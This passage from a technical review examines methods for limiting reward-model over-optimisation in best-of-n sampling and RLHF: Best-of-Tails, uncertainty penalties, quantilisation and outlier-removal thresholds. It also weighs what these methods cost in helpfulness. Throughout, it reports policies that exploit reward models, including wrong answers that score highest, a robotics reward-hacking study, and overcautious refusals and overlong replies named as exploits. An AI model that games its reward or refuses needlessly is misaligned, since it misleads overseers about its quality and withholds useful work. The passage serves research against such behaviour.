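A single value of $\lambda$ may be too cautious for some prompts and too aggressive for others. Best-of-Tails, the method from Hsu and colleagues, therefore sets the strength separately for each prompt. It scales rewards to between 0 and 1 and gives a response with reward $r$ the weight

$$w = \left[1 + (\alpha-1)\frac{r}{\lambda}\right]^{1/(\alpha-1)}.$$

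As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this weighting becomes exponential, as in soft best-of-n, and at $\alpha=2$ it is linear in the reward. With $\lambda=0.1$, a response with a reward of 1 gets 148 times the weight of one with a reward of 0.5 under exponential weighting, 2.9 times at $\alpha=1.5$ and 1.8 times at $\alpha=2$.

The method chooses $\alpha$ from an estimate of how tightly the top scores crowd towards the maximum. It calculates

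$$\hat\kappa = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{1-r_{(K+1)}}{1-r_{(i)}}, \qquad \alpha = 1+\frac{\hat\kappa}{\hat\kappa+\kappa_0},$$

where $r_{(i)}$ is the $i$th-highest reward and $K$ is about $\sqrt{n}$. In the main experiments $\kappa_0$ was the median estimate across prompts, so a typical prompt got $\alpha=1.5$. More crowding leads to more cautious selection.

Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with up to 1,024 responses per prompt. The exponential methods typically over-optimised, and linear weighting stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached a higher peak than linear weighting and avoided the exponential methods' later decline. It still gives the highest-scoring response the largest weight, and $\hat\kappa$ depends only on proxy rewards, so it can't show whether the top responses are good or exploit the reward model.

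Soft selection helped only modestly in a November 2026 robotics study. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 75 candidate movements at each decision from a model that turns images and instructions into robot actions. A simulator with deliberate errors predicted each movement's result and scored it for safety and progress. The table gives the share of episodes in which the robot finished its task without breaking a safety rule, using the setting the researchers highlight for each error. Without selection, the share was 43.8%.

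| Simulator error | Highest score chosen | Soft selection |
|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| Noise in object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% |

Each figure comes from 600 episodes, so the largest gain is only about one and a half standard errors. Choosing the highest score from an error-free simulator gave 49.8%, less than soft selection achieved with two of the faulty simulators, so the gains may not come entirely from avoiding simulator errors.

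Khattar and colleagues also tried discarding every movement that the simulator predicted to be unsafe. With noisy object positions, the number of decisions that led to an unsafe movement still rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75 candidates. They conclude that no rule based on the simulator's predictions can filter out these movements. The removal rule has the same limitation, because it could discard an unsafe movement with an extreme score only by also discarding safe movements that scored as highly.

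### Penalising unfamiliar responses

Pessimistic selection adds information that the score lacks. It lowers the score of any response on which the reward model's judgement seems uncertain, then picks the highest adjusted score. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure uncertainty by training a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network predicts poorly on unfamiliar text, so they subtract its error from the reward:

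$$r(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(x,y)-T(x,y)\rVert^2,$$

where $T$ is the reward model's features and $P$ the network's prediction.

They trained the network only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested it on GSM8K and two harder sets. The answers came from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The first column of results gives the best accuracy that the reward model reached at any $n$, and the others give accuracy at $n=512$.

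| Test set | Reward only, best $n$ | Reward only | Penalty only | Reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, combining the reward with the penalty worked better than using the reward model alone at its best $n$, so the penalty did more than undo the decline beyond that point. On the harder sets, choosing the most familiar answer without using the reward worked better than combining the two. The reward model's errors on those sets were probably too widespread to fix by filtering out a few extreme scores.

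In one example, an exploit ranked first without an unusually high reward. The question asked for the difference between Raymond's laundry and David's. The answer with the highest reward of 1,000 used half of David's laundry instead of half of Sarah's and ignored the required answer format. With the penalty, it dropped to 996th. Its reward was 0.15, while a correct answer that ranked 976th on another question had a reward of 0.31. A single reward threshold for all questions could not have removed the wrong answer without also removing the correct one.

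How well the penalty works depends on which features the network learns to predict. When Yu and colleagues used features from a randomly initialised network instead, accuracy on GSM8K at $n=512$ never exceeded 74.9%.

### The case for plain best-of-n

Earlier theoretical work judged best-of-n by average true reward and found it inferior to more cautious methods. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge it by win rate instead, since developers usually evaluate language models that way. The reward model ranks some pairs of responses from the reference policy wrongly. Best-of-n can't make any response more than $n$ times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so it can multiply the effect of those errors by at most about $n$. A larger $n$ raises this limit but also makes it easier to find good responses.

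They prove that, in the worst case, best-of-n with the right $n$ balances these effects as well as any method using the same samples and scores, up to a logarithmic factor. This supports tuning $n$ before adding a filter. But win rate counts a disastrous response the same as a slightly worse one. A method that beats the reference policy 99% of the time and produces something dangerous the other 1% has a win rate of 99%. The proof therefore doesn't cover rare exploits that do serious harm, where removing outliers could be most valuable.

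Sriraman and Block write that best-of-n exploits the reward model when $n$ is too large. They propose drawing $n$ responses and returning a random one from the $n/M$ with the highest rewards. This makes no response more than about $M$ times as likely as it is under ordinary sampling, however large $n$ is. But they expect plain best-of-n to remain the standard method where developers can tune $n$.

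### Quantilisation

Choosing at random from the top fraction is an older idea called quantilisation. Jessica Taylor proposed it in *Quantilizers*, a 2016 workshop paper whose abstract appears in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015). Taylor was concerned about agents that maximise an incomplete goal, such as making money on the stock market without regard for whether they cause a crash. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses a large heap of apples containing one rotten apple to illustrate why random choice helps. A random pick is very likely safe, but a search for the highest score could select the rotten apple if its score is wrong.

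A quantiliser that draws from the top fraction $q$ makes each response at most $1/q$ times as likely as under the reference policy. If harm can't be negative, the quantiliser's average harm is therefore at most $1/q$ times the reference policy's, however wrong the reward model is. The removal rule doesn't guarantee this, because best-of-n can still concentrate on responses that score just below the threshold.

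The earlier mixture, in which 0.1% of responses are exploits with an average score of 4, shows the difference. The table is for a very large sample, and the removal rule selects the highest-scoring response that remains.

| Method | Chance of choosing an exploit | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Removal at $k=2$ | 0.1% | 1.01 |
| Removal at $k=3$ | 6% | 1.37 |
| Removal at $k=4$ | 78% | −0.33 |
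| Quantilisation, top 1% | 9.5% | 1.13 |
| Quantilisation, top 10% | 1% | 0.86 |

Removal gives the best result at $k=3$ and the worst at $k=4$. Quantilisation never does as well as the best threshold, but a poor choice of $q$ does less harm here than a poor choice of $k$. Quantilisation also requires no assumption about what rewards the exploits receive.

The drawback of quantilization is that it often passes over the best response. *When to use quantilization* argues that the method is most useful when fairly common actions do much better than typical ones. If no such actions exist, imitating the reference policy is better.

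A developer could also combine the two methods by discarding the highest-scoring responses and sampling at random from the band just below them. In the example where the top 5% of responses are worthless, drawing from the top 10% gives an average true reward of 0.46, while drawing between the 85th and 95th percentiles gives 0.90. The advantage again depends on knowing where the fault begins, since the lower band may contain exploits too.

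## The cost to helpfulness

Any threshold based only on the score will discard some excellent responses along with those that exploit the reward model. No published study appears to have measured how much helpfulness RLHF loses this way. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reviews earlier methods of filtering samples in RLHF. The methods it lists select by the gap in reward between two responses, or by reward combined with length, and none discards a response for scoring unusually high. Any estimate of the loss must therefore rely on calculation and on experiments on related questions.

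### Excellent responses discarded

Best-of-n gives the simplest case. Suppose the policy writes 100 responses to a prompt, and quality and reward-model error are independent, normal and equally variable. Suppose also that the developer knows the mean and standard deviation of the scores. The highest score then averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. (Yu and colleagues give a general upper limit of $\sqrt{2\log n}$, which is 3.03 for 100 responses.) A rule with $k=2$ discards the top response on 90% of prompts, and the best remaining response has an expected score of

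$$k-\int_{-\infty}^{k}\big[\,1-\Phi(k)+\Phi(w)\,\big]^{n}\,dw,$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. The term in brackets is the probability that a response either exceeds the threshold or scores at most $w$. For $n=100$ and $k=2$ the result is 1.86. Best-of-20 does equally well without a filter, so the other 80 responses add nothing. Sampling more doesn't help much either. With 1,000 responses the unfiltered winner averages 3.24, but the filtered one averages only 1.98.

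Because quality and error have equal variance, a response's expected true reward is half its score. The filter therefore lowers the winner's expected true reward by about a quarter, from 1.25 to 0.93, or from 1.77 to 1.31 in standard deviations of true reward.

The calculation so far assumes that no responses exploit the reward model. The last two columns of the table use the earlier mixture, in which 0.1% of responses are exploits with an average score of 4 and a true reward of −1.

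| Rule, best-of-100 | Winning score, no exploits | True reward, no exploits | Chance that an exploit wins, mixture | True reward, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 2.51 | 1.25 | 8.7% | 1.06 |
| $k=4$ | 2.50 | 1.25 | 4.2% | 1.16 |
| $k=3$ | 2.39 | 1.20 | 1.0% | 1.18 |
| $k=2$ | 1.86 | 0.93 | 0.1% | 0.93 |

At $k=4$ the rule does almost no harm if there are no exploits and helps modestly if there are. At $k=2$ it stops nearly every exploit but still leaves the developer worse off than with no filter, and would do better than no filter only if exploited responses had a true reward below about −2.4. The rule with $k=4$ looks much safer here than it did with a very large sample, because only about one in ten groups of 100 contains an exploit.

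*RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark covering dozens of reward models, notes that their score distributions are usually not close to a standard normal. If the upper tail is longer than a standard normal's and the scores in it are accurate, removing them reduces helpfulness more than the table shows.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on how losing the best response affects DPO. The study used 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2 and 41,633 from UltraFeedback, each with five responses from a mix of sources. A 27-billion-parameter reward model ranked each set of five. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on preference pairs, varying either the chosen or the rejected response while keeping the other fixed. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates after DPO. The model's win rate before DPO was 12.7%.

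| Preferred response | Rejected response | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 20.9% | 36.5% |
| Second-best | Worst | 17.4% | 30.9% |
| Middle | Worst | 17.0% | 26.7% |
| Second-worst | Worst | 15.2% | 25.8% |
| Best | Second-worst | 19.2% | 34.5% |
| Best | Middle | 19.3% | 34.2% |
| Best | Second-best | 19.6% | 33.6% |

Using the second-best response instead of the best as the preferred response lowered the win rate by 3.5 points on one dataset and 5.6 on the other. Changing the rejected response never lowered it by more than 2.9 points. A better preferred response usually also widens the gap between it and the rejected one, so Pan and colleagues ran separate comparisons that kept the preferred responses identical and changed only the gap. Widening the gap added 0.8 to 1.4 points, while raising the quality of the preferred responses at a roughly constant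 gap added 7.1 to 8.7.

These figures probably overstate how much the removal rule would reduce helpfulness, because they reflect losing the top response on every prompt. A per-prompt rule with $k=2$ would remove nothing from a group of five. In the experiment with 400 samples per prompt, by contrast, dropping the top response slightly helped in the best pairing. Those 400 samples came from a single policy, so the second-best was probably almost as good as the best, whereas Pan's five responses came from a mix of sources and could differ a great deal.

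The best UltraFeedback set included preferred responses with scores as high as 21.0, about 4.5 standard deviations above that set's mean. Pan and colleagues did not try training without them, so those responses may have helped, harmed or made no difference. Pan and colleagues prove that in an idealised form of DPO, which can adjust each response's probability separately, a good response absent from the data never becomes more likely. In a real model, it can still become more likely if it resembles responses that remain in the data.

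### A weaker training signal

Removing outliers also makes the remaining scores more alike, which can slow reinforcement learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) proves that a policy improves slowly if the reward model gives similar scores to the responses the policy is likely to write, even if the ranking is perfect. The time needed to raise true reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the variance of the scores on each prompt, averaged over the training prompts.

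In experiments on Pythia-2.8B, with a gold reward model supplying the true reward, one proxy reward model ranked every pair correctly, but its rewards had a variance of only 0.11. Other proxies ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own outputs correctly, with variances from 0.31 to 0.63. The perfectly accurate proxy raised true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones did. Reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one epoch. With longer training, true reward under the less accurate proxies levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, so their advantage need not last.

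The theorem suggests that the removal rule does little harm on most prompts. Cutting off a normal distribution two standard deviations above the mean reduces its variance by 11%, which raises $V^{-1/3}$ by 4%. At $k=3$, the variance falls by 1.3%. The harm is large only where one response supplies most of the variance, as in the earlier group of eight scores, where removing the 6.0 cuts the variance by a factor of 68 and raises $V^{-1/3}$ about fourfold. GRPO offsets much of this effect by dividing by the group's standard deviation. If the 6.0 was an exploit, the policy is also better off without that signal.

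Some methods keep the responses that an outlier filter would discard. *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (2025) trains on the subset of responses with the greatest variance in reward, and proves that such a subset can always be formed from only the highest and lowest scorers.

*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) tested discarding correct answers in mathematics, where a program checks the result. On problems that the model solved at least half the time, the researchers removed correct answers until there were only as many as incorrect ones. Average accuracy over eight attempts fell from 34.5% to 33.2%, slightly below the 34.0% of ordinary GRPO, and training was no faster. This is only indirect evidence, because the discarded answers were common successes rather than outliers. Still, it shows that good examples can be worth keeping even when the policy produces many of them.

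### Lost distinctions among good answers

Capping can blur the difference between good answers and the best ones. Removal also loses that difference, and it ranks the best answers below merely good ones. How much this matters depends on what the highest-scoring responses are like.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that the ability to tell excellent responses from merely great ones decides how well training works. They express both proxy and true reward as percentiles of the starting policy's responses. If $t(u)$ is the true percentile of a response at proxy percentile $u$, the ideal policy under a KL penalty has an average true reward of

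$$\frac{\int_0^1 t(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}.$$

The ideal policy weights responses exponentially by proxy reward, so with $\beta=0.1$ the top 10% make up 63% of its output. When Zhang and colleagues reversed the ranking of the best responses, the win rate looked acceptable at low KL divergence but collapsed as the divergence grew. The win rate came close to the best possible at moderate KL divergence when the proxy ranked only the top 10% correctly. They conclude that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors in the high-reward region.

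That could sound like a reason to cut the region out. Their formula shows that it depends on the kind of error. The next table uses $\beta=0.1$ and compares the ideal policy with one that never produces the 10% of responses with the highest proxy rewards. Both have a KL divergence of 1.30. (The filter here works by percentile, because percentiles never lie more than 1.73 standard deviations above their mean and a rule with $k=2$ would do nothing.)

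| What the highest-scoring 10% contains | True reward, all responses | True reward, top 10% excluded |
|---|---|---|
| The best responses, in the right order | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| The best responses, in reverse order | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| The worst responses, swapped with the best | 0.33 | 0.80 |

At this setting, it is better not to filter, even if the reward model ranks the best responses in exactly the reverse order, because every response in the top group is still excellent. Filtering helps only if the top group also contains bad responses.

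Zhang and colleagues tried to fix the ranking, using the same kind of rubric reward as Yang and colleagues. GPT-4.1 wrote a first rubric for each prompt, then refined it by comparing strong responses and adding whatever distinguished them. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on each version of the rubrics. The table covers the medical prompts and gives win rates against Qwen3-8B, as judged by GPT-4.1. HealthBench is a separate medical benchmark with criteria from experts. The last two columns show how often the rubric agreed with the judge on pairs of strong responses and pairs of weaker ones, counting ties as wrong.

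| Rubric | Win rate | HealthBench | Agreement, strong pairs | Agreement, weaker pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 21.7% | 0.300 | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Refined with one good pair | 22.4% | 0.291 | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| Refined with one great pair | 26.5% | 0.316 | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Refined with four great pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Refined with four great pairs from varied models | 34.4% | 0.351 | 47.9% | 69.8% |

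The policy improved as agreement on strong pairs rose, except in the last step, when agreement fell slightly but the policy still improved. In longer runs, policies trained on the first rubric or on one refined with a single pair peaked early and then declined rapidly, while those trained on the most refined rubrics declined later. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, which may have inflated the win rates, but HealthBench scores also rose.

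In each round of refinement, the method compares the two highest-scoring responses to identify how they differ. Filtering out high-reward outliers first could remove exactly those responses. The loss of ranking information would be limited, because agreement on pairs of strong responses is low and a reward model that can't order the best responses holds little information about their ranking. However, filtering could still discard responses that are good examples.

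### Uneven removal across prompt types

A pooled threshold can concentrate nearly all these losses on one kind of request. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025), a study of the small OPT-350M model, reports average scores of −1.15 on helpfulness prompts and −3.68 on harmful ones for its best version. Suppose a batch contains equal numbers of both, and the scores of each type are normal with a standard deviation of 1. The pooled threshold at $k=2$ is then 0.81, which removes 2.5% of the responses to helpfulness prompts and about four in a million of the responses to harmful ones. With a standard deviation of 2, it removes 4% and 0.14%. The filter would therefore miss almost all instances of an exploit on the harmful prompts, such as a refusal that ignores what the user asked.

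The source of the prompts can have the same effect. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe for an open language model, scored several preference datasets with one reward model. Responses in one of them, Arena Human Preference, were by far the longest, and both preferred and rejected responses received high positive scores. A filter that applies one cutoff to a mixed batch would therefore discard ordinary Arena responses because responses from that dataset generally score high.

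Subtracting each type's mean is not enough if the spreads differ. If helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 1 and harmlessness scores 0.5, a pooled rule with $k=2$ removes 5.7% of helpfulness scores and 0.08% of harmlessness scores. How a developer trains the reward model can change these spreads. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models on helpfulness data, harmlessness data or both. The models trained on both gave scores bunched closer to zero, even on comparisons they still got right. A fixed score limit chosen for a helpfulness-only reward model could therefore remove far fewer responses when used with one trained on both.

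Setting thresholds separately for each task type avoids most of the problem. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) similarly normalises scores within each domain before selecting prompts, because score distributions differ between domains.

### The over-optimised model as a baseline

All the losses above are relative to a policy that makes good use of its highest-scoring responses. If over-optimisation has already made the policy less helpful, removing those responses could make it more helpful than it would be without the filter. In the rubric experiment by Yang and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter model's gold score on science questions peaked at 67.5% and later averaged 50.4%. A hypothetical filtered run that held steady at 64% would be 3.5 points below the peak and 13.6 points above the later average.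 Both comparisons matter because a developer who can recognise the peak can stop there without a filter, but one who can't may end up with the later policy.

Overrating and underrating responses may not be equally harmful. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) scored each response with several reward estimates and trained one policy on the highest estimate and another on the lowest. Over 1,000 steps of PPO, overrating responses did significantly more damage than underrating them. This supports tolerating some mistaken removals to prevent a few overrated responses from steering training. But the experiment changed the scores of all responses, so it doesn't show how many excellent ones are worth giving up.

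Shen and colleagues, who filtered prompts, provide the closest training evidence that avoiding high scores can help. They had added five million prompts to an original million and seen no improvement. Their reward model compared each response with a reference answer, with 0.5 meaning equal quality, and about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5. When they inspected the outputs, they found that many high-scoring ones exploited the reward model and were worse than the reference. This exploitation became more frequent and severe as scores rose.

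They then kept only the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts and trained again. For a model of about 150 billion parameters, the overall test score rose from 34.0 with the original prompts alone to 35.1. In tests on a smaller model, keeping 20% or 50% gave worse results than keeping 10%. Human evaluators scored the larger model higher, at 67.6 against 64.4, when the team combined this selection with an early emphasis on mathematics and coding. The evaluators did not score a model trained with the selection alone.

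Low-scoring prompts are also harder, which may account for part of the gain. Dropping a prompt discards every response to it, good and bad, whereas the removal rule would drop only the highest-scoring ones. The study shows that high scores can be a warning sign in a large RLHF system, but it does not show that removing individual responses would have made the model more helpful.

### A fair test

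A direct test would train policies from the same starting point with no removal and with $k$ set to 2, 3 and 4. Each value of $k$ would need two runs, one with the threshold computed once from the reference policy and one with it recomputed during training. With 32 responses per prompt, even $k=4$ could remove a response based on a single prompt's scores. Every run should generate and score the same number of responses and make the same number of updates, so that the runs with removal don't use more compute.

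Two further controls would help to explain any difference. One would discard the same number of responses at random, to separate the effect of removing high scorers from that of training on less data. The other would cap scores at the same threshold. The researchers should report the unfiltered run at both its best and last checkpoints, since removal might do better than the over-optimised policy but worse than early stopping. They should choose checkpoints on one set of prompts and report results on another.

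People, not the reward model, should judge helpfulness. To control for length, reviewers could compare responses of similar length, or the researchers could fit the AlpacaEval length correction to human choices. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, detecting a win rate of 52% rather than 50% takes about 4,900 independent comparisons, while detecting 55% takes about 780. Results for harmless and harmful requests should be reported separately, because a gain on one could offset a loss on the other in a combined result.

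The test also needs a separate count of exploited responses, because a method can reduce both exploitation and helpfulness. In *Countdown-Code*, some defences brought the hacking rate below 20% but also hurt performance on the real task. Reviewers who cannot see the scores could label random samples of removed and kept responses. They could start with categories based on the exploits shown in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, which include overcautious refusals and overlong replies.

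Reviewers should also compare each removed response with a typical kept response to the same prompt. The share of removed responses they prefer would most directly estimate how often the rule discards a good response. If scores are normally distributed and $k=3$, collecting 200 removed responses would require generating about 148,000 in total.
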